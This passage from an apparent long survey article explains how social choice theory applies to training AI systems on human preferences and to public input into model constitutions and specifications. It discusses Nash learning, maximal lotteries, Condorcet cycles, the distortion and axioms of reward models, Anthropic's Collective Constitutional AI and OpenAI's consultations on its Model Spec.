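
Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this game into a training method at Google DeepMind. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. Because it doesn't give each response a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the language model π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

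max over π, min over π′, of P(π's response is preferred to π′'s)

For a single prompt with no penalty for drift, the solution is the maximal lottery over responses. Game theorists call this solution a Nash equilibrium, which is where the method gets its name.

Munos and colleagues argue that the result reflects a divided population better than RLHF does. Suppose 34% of annotators rank the colours as Ana does, 33% as Bob does and 33% as Carla does. Red has a slightly higher Borda count than the other colours, so RLHF without a drift penalty would produce a model that always answers red. If Carla's group had the 34% instead, the model would always answer blue. The maximal lottery would change only slightly, from 34% red, 34% green and 32% blue in the first case to 34% red, 32% green and 34% blue in the second.

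Training may never settle at the equilibrium, even if the model's average over time approaches the lottery. A model that answers red too often loses to green, so training moves it towards green, then blue, then back to red. To address this, the DeepMind researchers compare the model's responses with those of a mixture of the current model and the original one. They prove that in an idealised setting the model itself then converges to the equilibrium of the game with a drift penalty.

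The researchers tested the method on text summarisation, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The judge preferred the best version's summaries to those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but it preferred the RLHF model's summaries to those of several other versions. The researchers had not tuned the methods carefully, and they say the experiment was not meant to show that either is superior.

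Earlier methods of this kind trained two models against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that one model can be trained against itself instead, because both players in the game have the same options and opposite payoffs. The model produces several responses, and each response's reward is the share of the others it is preferred to. A response's reward therefore changes as the model being trained changes, unlike a score from an ordinary reward model.

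Swamy and colleagues tested this self-play on simulated robots, not language models. In one test, a four-legged robot's final position lost to any position slightly further round a circle, so no position was best. The robot learned to keep circling, which roughly matches the lottery. On tasks with a true reward, self-play generally learned at least as quickly as a method with a reward model. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because it had no reward model to average out the errors.

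*Jackpot!* reports a test on a language model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers invented groups of annotators, drew 2,048 comparisons from each, and trained the model to name a favourite colour:

| Invented annotators | Answer after RLHF | Answer after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| The same five without green | Blue | Blue |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | One colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

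In the first two rows, green's effect on the Borda count carries over to a trained model. The experiment confirms that self-play can compute a maximal lottery when the answers are single words, but it is not evidence that people prefer the resulting chatbot.

Maximal lotteries also protect minorities less than you might expect from a random method. If there are only two answers, the lottery always picks the one the majority prefers, even if the majority is 51%. Nash learning would therefore leave out the Pell Grant, just as RLHF does.

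### How often preferences form cycles

The case for randomising therefore depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, if there are no ties, some reward model agrees with every majority verdict exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that Nash learning without a drift penalty randomises between answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

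With three responses, cycles are fairly rare. If all mixtures of the six possible rankings are equally likely, about 6% of them produce a cycle. But with at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators.

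These results assume that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a popularity weight, and an annotator ranks from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly more popular than the rest.

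The second assumption implies that the chance of an annotator ranking one response above another follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a reward model could represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a limited number of annotators happen to disagree in a circular way. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences, but their theorem is better evidence that majorities in small samples are unreliable when many responses are about equally good.

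Data from real people are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. The first arises because the model treats different responses as the same, and the second because no set of scores can fit the comparisons. On ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues, giving the model more detailed descriptions of the options reduced the first part and increased the second. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But the second part also includes preferences that form no cycle but whose odds fail to multiply, like those of the eleven voters, so its size doesn't measure how often real majorities form cycles.

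### Guarantees about average welfare

A different argument for Nash learning does not depend on cycles. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of training methods, meaning the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what the trained model delivers. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers y to y′ with probability

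σ(η × (u(y) − u(y′)))

The number η measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. If η is 10, someone who values one response 0.1 more than another chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who values it 0.5 more chooses it 99% of the time. Inconsistent choices are useful because they show that a preference is weak.

However, comparisons don't always show which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose η is 10 and 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B. The other 95.2% get 0 from A and 0.01 from B. The small group almost always chooses A, while the large group chooses B only 52.5% of the time. Each answer therefore wins half of all comparisons, although A's average utility is about five times B's. If there are many answers exactly as good as B for each group, every pair is tied and no method can identify A from the comparisons.

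Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2, which is 5 in this example. Nash learning achieves this limit when η is large:

| | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift | about η/2 | at least about η, at most a multiple of η² |
| Limited drift from the original model | about η/2 | grows exponentially with η, and can be unbounded |

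The second row compares each method with the best model allowed to drift equally far. When drift is limited, training can make only some improvements, and which ones it makes depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF without a separate reward model, has the same distortion.

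Nash learning's distortion does not grow with the number of alternatives, unlike that of classical voting rules. But these are worst-case results for a single prompt with unlimited data, and they don't imply that RLHF does twice as badly in practice. High average utility can also come with great harm to a few people.

### Protecting minorities

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF can follow a majority and ignore a minority. Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each group of annotators and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

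Maximizing the worst-off group's score requires comparing how well off the groups are, but comparisons of responses reveal only differences in score within each group. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant lowers well-off students' score by 1 and raises low-income students' score by 50. If both groups' scores are set to zero when the chatbot omits the grant, the lowest score is −1 when it mentions the grant and 0 when it doesn't, so it should leave the grant out. If low-income students start at 10 and the others at 60, the lowest score is 59 when the chatbot mentions the grant and 10 when it doesn't, so it should mention the grant. Someone has to choose these starting scores, and the choice can change what the chatbot should say.

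Other researchers instead set a minimum level of welfare for each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, such as detail and caution. One number per feature is then enough to summarise a model's effect on everyone, and together these numbers form the model's "impact". If a model's impact is 0.2 for detail and −0.1 for caution, someone who weights these features 3 and 4 gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 compared with a model that picks responses at random.

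Under this framework, a developer can maximise total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. The researchers calculated the effects for 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses, using preferences estimated from their choices. Both RLHF and the model with the highest total welfare left some annotators worse off than random responses would. Floors limited the harm but lowered average welfare, and a small number of annotators accounted for the reduction. The researchers did not train a chatbot, so the guarantees hold only as far as a few features capture what people want.

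Another approach preserves the disagreement among annotators. Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, who also co-wrote the survey, proposed in 2025 to train a small ensemble of reward models to reproduce the split among annotators. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. Three reward models that each rank the colours as Ana, Bob or Carla does would together reproduce their cycle, although each model's ranking is consistent. A developer can train a language model on each reward model and then pick one at random for every answer, show users several answers, or let them choose. The developer does not need to sort annotators into groups first.

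What annotators reveal limits all these aims. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but anyone who cares about the worst-off would pick the first answer. Each answer wins half the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues credit Chidambaram and colleagues and Ge and colleagues with proving that one comparison per person can't support such egalitarian choices, even in simplified models. With two comparisons per person and some mild conditions, a developer can work out how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population and then pursue any measure of welfare.

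The second comparison helps because it shows which opinions go together. In the example, each person asked about two similar pairs would answer consistently if the group were divided and haphazardly if its members were indifferent. This improvement could be easy to make, since developers would only need to record which comparisons came from the same person and use that record in training.

### Annotators who lie

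Under the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, addresses this problem with a method called Median-of-MLEs. The method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median of the estimates, which limits the effect of exaggeration much as it did in the example of the town choosing a library site. It is only approximately strategy-proof because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels.

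*Algorithmic Impact* sets aside the problem of estimating preferences and examines which ways of combining them are strategy-proof. One is the random dictatorship that Gibbard studied in 1977, in which one person is drawn at random and gets what they want. The researchers prove that a single model, which gives different answers with suitable probabilities, can give each person the same expected welfare as a random draw among separate models built for each person, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

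The drawback of a random dictatorship is that its distortion is unbounded. If a few people feel very strongly and nearly everyone else has a slight preference the other way, the draw will usually favour the slight preference. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and chatbot responses, this pattern was too rare to cause such large losses.

The same work finds that ordinary RLHF can be strategy-proof if annotators always choose the response they prefer and judge the same mix of questions that the model will later face. This is consistent with the warning about the Borda count, because here the model only chooses between two given responses, at random, with probabilities that match the annotators' votes on average. A chatbot that composes its own answers, and that developers have tuned strongly towards the highest score, does not meet those conditions.

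## Public input into the rules that AI systems follow

People can vote on the principles behind a model's responses as well as on the responses themselves. A constitution, or model specification, is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Developers use this document to train the model, and once they publish it, outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with it. Since 2023, a few projects have asked ordinary people to help write one.

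### Collective Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran the first of these projects in 2023. They asked Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

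Participants used a version of Polis in which they had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a written principle cannot give a model the means to report anything.

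Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's usual score, which multiplies the shares of the two groups that agree with a statement. They took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group.

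*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. But a bare majority could not pass a statement. Even with unanimous support in one group, a statement needed 72% in the other. The formula works more like a veto, protecting each group from rules it dislikes but giving it no way to obtain a rule that matters only to its own members. If low-income students were one group and well-off students the other, a principle about mentioning financial aid might have 95% support in the first and 20% in the second, and it would fail with a score of 0.19.

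Huang and colleagues see Polis as a mixture of social choice theory and deliberation, because participants both vote and write what they vote on.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a model with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had published in 2022. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. A language model then compares pairs of answers, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and its choices replace human judgements of harm in the reward model's training data.

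Training therefore still involves a vote. When principles conflict, the reward model combines them as it combines annotators' judgments, so under the same ideal conditions its scores follow a Borda count in which the principles are the voters. Merging duplicates matters because an idea that appears six times gets six votes. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues concede that they did not ask participants how to trade one principle off against another, and left that to the model.

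About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same:

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
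| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference is barely statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

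These differences fit the two constitutions, but they do not show how closely either model follows its own. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had investigated whether a model trained this way obeys a specific principle. The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle from the public constitution, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

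### OpenAI's consultations

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The company was paying for new methods and said from the start that the results would not bind it.

In early 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies and said it wanted "much more broad public input". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four answers to each, and explained their rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution.

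A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it could mean that everyone agrees with the Spec four times out of five, or that four fifths of people always agree with it and the rest never do. The second case would be much more worrying, but OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research.

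OpenAI used two procedures, neither of them a voting rule, to turn participants' rankings and comments into changes to the Spec. In one, a model proposed new wording and kept whatever brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. If closeness is measured by agreement on pairs of answers, this resembles Kemeny's rule, except that it can choose only rankings that some wording of the Spec would produce. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated procedure had missed. OpenAI's account of the procedures does not use social choice theory.

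Proposals from both procedures went to an internal review, which adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidelines on political content changed. The reviewers also considered risks that the rankings could not reveal. For example, someone might like a persuasive political message in a single conversation without thinking about a campaign that sends millions of them.

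### Letting a language model draft the options

Participants in these studies judged existing statements or answers. Two other methods use a language model to write new ones and draw on guarantees or voting rules from social choice theory.

Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed generative social choice in 2023, with one of OpenAI's grants. Their aim is a short list of statements that represents a whole population. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who agree with each other should be able to claim one. The method has four steps:

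1. Everyone answers some questions in their own words, and a language model uses the answers to predict how highly each person would rate any given statement.
2. The model looks for the statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
3. The 20 people who rate it highest are now represented, and they leave the process.
4. The model repeats the search with those who remain, until there are five statements.

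As a result, no group of 20 people can all rate some other statement at or above a given level while each rates their assigned statement below it. Suppose there were such a group, and take the round in which its first member left. All 20 were still present when that round began, so the model could have chosen the statement they preferred. The statement it chose instead must have satisfied the 20 people assigned to it at least as well. The member who left was one of those people, and so rates their assigned statement at or above the given level.

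Under this rule, a fifth of the population can get a statement onto the list even if everyone else dislikes it, much as a minority controls its share of a budget under the method of equal shares. Collective Constitutional AI would have excluded that statement. But the five statements may contradict each other, so the list is more useful for showing a developer the range of opinion than for instructing a single model.

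The proof assumes perfect predictions and a perfect search, but language models only approximate both. In a pilot about how much chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements.

The Habermas machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to find one statement that a group can share. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, the machine revises it, and the members themselves vote on the results.

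The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it compares chains of majorities, and the strength of a chain is the size of its smallest majority. In the thirteen-voter cycle, James beats Peter with 7 votes, but Peter beats Paul with 8 and Paul beats James with 9. The chain from Peter to James therefore has strength 8, which exceeds James's 7, so Peter ranks above James. The method also suits machine-written options because adding near-copies of a statement neither helps nor hurts the idea it expresses.

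More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the trials. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. The lead is modest, and people can converge on a well-written text without resolving much. Still, the members' own votes provide a check on the predicted ones, and virtual democracy usually lacks such a check. The trials dealt with British public policy, not rules for AI.

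### Who writes the rules in 2026

Companies still write these documents themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as its authors. It acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers, but not a panel of the public. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model.

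Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, and some critics want firmer rules for revisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests that the company promise to consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, before any change, and to announce publicly when it overrules either of them. The public would then learn of these disagreements but would still have no say in the changes.

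OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within these, and users direct the model's work within both. Most people's influence therefore comes from adjusting the model for themselves, and they can only comment on the shared rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked them to say where they disagree with the new balance. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in projects like its 2025 study.

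The revision also rules out something close to coherent extrapolated volition. GPT may help users reflect on what they want, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that few people would object to the five values but they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. Public consultations can have the same weakness. In the Anthropic experiment, the gap between the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed with the typical statement was 75 percentage points. That may reflect real consensus about chatbots, but it is also easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. Asking participants to choose between two good principles that conflict would reveal more.

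### Samples, agendas and the final say

Who was left out of these projects matters more than how few people took part. Anthropic's study covered only Americans who already knew something about generative AI, at a time when, by one survey, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. OpenAI's covered only people who could read English. Critics point out that a thousand people are very few compared with the number who use the models, but a random sample of that size estimates a country's opinion to within about three percentage points.

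Small samples become a problem when each participant sees only some of the statements. The Anthropic study averaged at most about 139 votes per statement, of which roughly 49 would have come from the smaller opinion group. An estimate of 85% agreement in that group could easily be wrong by ten points, enough to move many statements across the cut-off.

A second criticism is that the company sets the agenda. Anthropic's researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and based seven of them on the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues reply that the opening statements probably made little difference among 275, and they published their data and code so that others can try a different selection rule. Their reply addresses the choice of opening statements better than the choice of question. Participants could propose rules for a chatbot, but they could not vote on whether the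 company should build a more powerful one. OpenAI's participants had even less freedom, because the company chose all the prompts.

The most basic objection is that the results are only advice, but this arrangement has some merit. The company is responsible for harm that participants may not foresee, and Lafont's objection to blind deference would apply to a binding panel as much as to a citizens' assembly. OpenAI also released its data and discussed changes it had declined to make, so outsiders can see some of the cases where it overruled the participants.

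Huang and colleagues appeal to Gabriel's idea of a fair process, arguing that every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote. But participants were equal only at the voting stage, and the researchers controlled what came before and after. Participants could at least have voted on the final text. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to express, and that it could find out whether it had understood those people correctly only by asking them.

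## Classical assumptions that fail in AI training

Voting theorists usually assume that a fixed group of people ranks a short list of options and that the result is final. Reward-model training violates almost all of these assumptions. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares it with an election, where every voter can rank every candidate and the aim is to pick a winner. In training, each annotator compares a few responses, few annotators see any one response, and the developer needs a formula that can also score responses nobody has seen.

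Dai and Fleisig divide the developer's task into combining the opinions of people who disagree and generalising from the responses those people saw to new ones. They argue that research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. To cover both, they restate some of the old axioms. Their version of unanimity applies to people and responses outside the data. Under it, if everyone in the population would prefer a to b by more than some margin, the reward model must score a above b by more than that margin.

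Some axioms of social choice theory do not suit AI training. A reward model scores responses rather than picking a winner, so Dai and Fleisig drop the condition that a majority's first choice should win. They also redefine Condorcet consistency to require a higher score for whichever response gives people the higher average reward. In the Pell Grant example, this condition favours mentioning the grant, although most students prefer a response that does not mention it.

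### Everyone ranks a short list

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats sparse feedback as a learning problem. The developer has a random sample of votes, each from one person on one question, such as which of two responses is better. The developer must use this sample to choose among the sets of answers a model can give.

A model trained on individual votes risks overfitting to them. Suppose 60% of people prefer the cautious answer to each of 1,000 questions, and the developer records one vote per question. A model that can set every answer separately can match all 1,000 votes. But this includes copying the 40% of votes that went the other way, so the model will match a new person's preferences only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that has to be cautious everywhere or frank everywhere would almost certainly end up giving the cautious answers, which match a new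 person's preferences 60% of the time.

For questions with two possible answers, Qiu proves that overfitting stops being a serious problem once the number of votes reaches

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant, and V (the VC dimension) is the largest number of questions that the available models can answer in every possible combination. In the example, V is 1,000 for the flexible model and 1 for the rigid one. With this many votes, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that, for all the available models at once, the share of the sample that agrees with a model is within ε of the share of the population that does. The model that agrees with the most sampled votes then comes within 2ε of the best agreement with the population that any available model can achieve.

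The result gives developers a reason to trust a sparse sample, but only if they draw both the people and the questions at random from those that matter. It also measures success by agreement, which does not show how a minority fares.

A version of Arrow's theorem still holds when a method uses only a sample. If questions have three or more possible answers and the model can give any combination of answers, no such method can satisfy a convergence condition and probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence all at once. Qiu extends this to models that can give only some combinations, and shows that the impossibility then depends on whether the questions have a certain cyclic structure.

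### The alternatives are distinct

Candidates in an election are different people, but a language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. In the thirteen-voter cycle, Peter and Paul tie under the Borda count. Suppose the three names stand for responses, and the developer adds a paraphrase of one of them. Annotators rank the paraphrase like the original against the other responses and split evenly between the two, which gives each of them 6.5 points:

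| Paraphrase added | Peter | Paul | James | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 11 | Tie |
| Of Peter | 20.5 | 19 | 18 | Peter and his paraphrase |
| Of Paul | 22 | 20.5 | 15 | Peter |
| Of James | 20 | 23 | 17.5 | Paul |

Adding a second version of Paul's response makes Peter's response win, even though no annotator has changed their mind, because most annotators prefer Peter's response to the added one.

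*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines robustness to approximate clones. A training method is robust if, for any tolerance, there is a distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one changes no score by more than the tolerance. The two similar responses must also receive scores within the tolerance of each other. This is stricter than the classical condition, which concerns only the winner. Standard reward-model training does not meet the stricter condition, as its link to the Borda count would suggest.

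Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses in crowded regions. Their method treats every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if the space is a square and three responses lie at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy now have a combined weight of 0.42, so the answer they share has gained little influence. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if people's opinions change gradually with distance.

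The researchers tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini both to write the descriptions and to play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions of romance scored highest until the researchers added near-copies, which put art ahead. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the scores. The researchers built this example to demonstrate the problem, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real training.

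The remedy also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. A poor measure might put "take this with alcohol" next to "do not take this with alcohol", even though people's opinions of the two differ sharply. An odd response that nobody would want can also get a large weight because no other response is near it.

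Maximal lotteries solve only part of the problem. Adding an exact copy does not affect them, but according to Halpern and colleagues, adding a near-copy can, no matter how similar it is to the original.

### Each alternative has its own score

Unanimity holds if training can set each response's score separately, as the Borda theorem assumes, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. Unanimity can fail when all the scores depend on the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and proves that training can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

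A small example shows how. Three annotators rank four answers that differ in how many sources they cite and how courteous they are, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Answer | Sources | Courtesy | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 0.85 |
| B | 4 | 100 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.007 |

Two annotators like sources and rank the answers A, B, D, C. The third dislikes sources and ranks them D, C, B, A. All three like courtesy, so they all prefer D to C. But the weights that best fit their rankings are about 0.31 for each source and −0.007 for each point of courtesy, so C scores higher than D.

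The problem comes from the pairs on which the annotators disagree. A has one more source than B and five more than C, yet the same two thirds of annotators prefer A both times. If only sources counted, the model would have to predict a much larger majority for A over C than for A over B. Treating courtesy as a fault improves the fit because it shrinks A's lead over C without affecting its lead over B. It also makes the model's prediction about C and D wrong, but this worsens the fit very little because they differ by a single point.

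The same failure occurs with any convex loss that meets mild conditions, not only with the Bradley-Terry model. Training with such a loss can also miss a majority ranking even when a weighted sum could have produced it, as happens here with A, B, D, C.

Keeping only the majority preference for each pair of responses does not restore unanimity when scores are computed as a weighted sum. Xiao and colleagues proved that this method works when every response has its own score, but a weighted sum may not be able to produce the full majority ranking, and then at least one majority must be overruled. A rule that uses only majority preferences treats unanimous and narrow majorities alike, so it may overrule a unanimous one. The Kemeny rule takes the size of majorities into account, but it also fails to guarantee unanimity if it has to choose among the rankings that a weighted sum can produce.

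*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum could put there, given the places already filled and every unanimous preference. In the example, it returns A, B, D, C. The rule respects unanimity, returns the majority ranking whenever a weighted sum can produce it, and runs in polynomial time. It requires data on which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair, and it assumes that a weighted sum can produce each annotator's ranking.

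A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably limited parameters. A larger model may correct a particular mistake, but it will violate unanimity on some other set of comparisons. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

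Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, which limits how often this failure can occur. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the voters can also be principles, as in Constitutional AI. With only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimity should be much more common, and a reward model that violates it could prefer an answer that is worse on all three.

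They also suggest repairing the data instead of the rule. Disagreement between voters limits how large the weights can become, so training mainly fits the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences. If comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly and every difference has the same length, unanimity holds for a weighted sum, even for responses outside the data. Rescaling the differences is easy and would make the pair C and D count as much as any other, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. Majority rankings can still fail under these conditions, but the two researchers doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% another, a compromise may be better than giving the 51% everything.

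In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) start with scores that are weighted sums of a response's features, and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. For example, if three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can never rank the middle one first, but adding 1.001 to its score does. New responses have no correction, so in practice the researchers use only the weighted sum and train it to get fewer pairs wrong. On one dataset of real preferences, this reduced violations by 16% compared with ordinary training.

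### The voters are the people affected

Citizens vote on laws that they will live under, but annotators work for the developer and may never use the model. Dai and Fleisig note that annotators may not represent the wider population and that the prompts they see are often hand-picked. Any guarantee about a voting rule then applies only to the annotators. If 80% of them prefer an answer that only 40% of users would choose, collecting more comparisons from them will just confirm the 80%. Weighting annotators to match the population helps if the developer knows which characteristics matter, but it cannot represent a group that has no annotators.

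Dai and Fleisig expect careless or biased judgements to be a more common problem than deliberate lies. Annotators may have poor incentives and incomplete instructions, and they may favour long or flattering answers. Someone might prefer both longer text and text without gender stereotypes, but care much more that the model learns to avoid the stereotypes, and a comparison does not reveal this difference in strength. They suggest adapting distortion to measure how much people could lose because of this missing information.

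Strategic voting is less of a worry in AI training than in classical social choice theory. Annotators with no stake in the result have little reason to misreport their preferences, and one annotator among many has little influence on a scoring formula. Dai and Fleisig cite work on a simpler learning problem in which about 10% of participants had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. But people who want something from the model, such as companies that hope it will recommend their products, would have an incentive to lie if a developer collected their feedback.

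### The group gets one outcome

A chatbot can answer each user differently, whereas a town that builds one library has to choose one site. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, short answers for everyone would disappoint the 40%, but a model that adapts to each user can satisfy both groups. Arrow's theorem does not apply here because the choice does not require a collective ranking.

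Most users supply too few comparisons to train a model of their own. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each user's reward as a mixture of shared components and estimate the mixture from a few choices. If the components were brevity, formality and caution, for example, a few comparisons could show how much someone cares about each. But no mixture of these could capture anything else the user cares about. Personalisation therefore moves part of the aggregation problem into the choice of components.

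Some questions also need a common answer. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must hold for all users. A developer can probably personalise how a model explains a mathematics problem, but how it discusses a conspiracy theory may have to be the same for everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe, which has led to calls for limits on it. Setting those limits for everybody is again a collective decision.

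### The result is final

A reward model's good properties can get lost when developers tune the language model with its scores.

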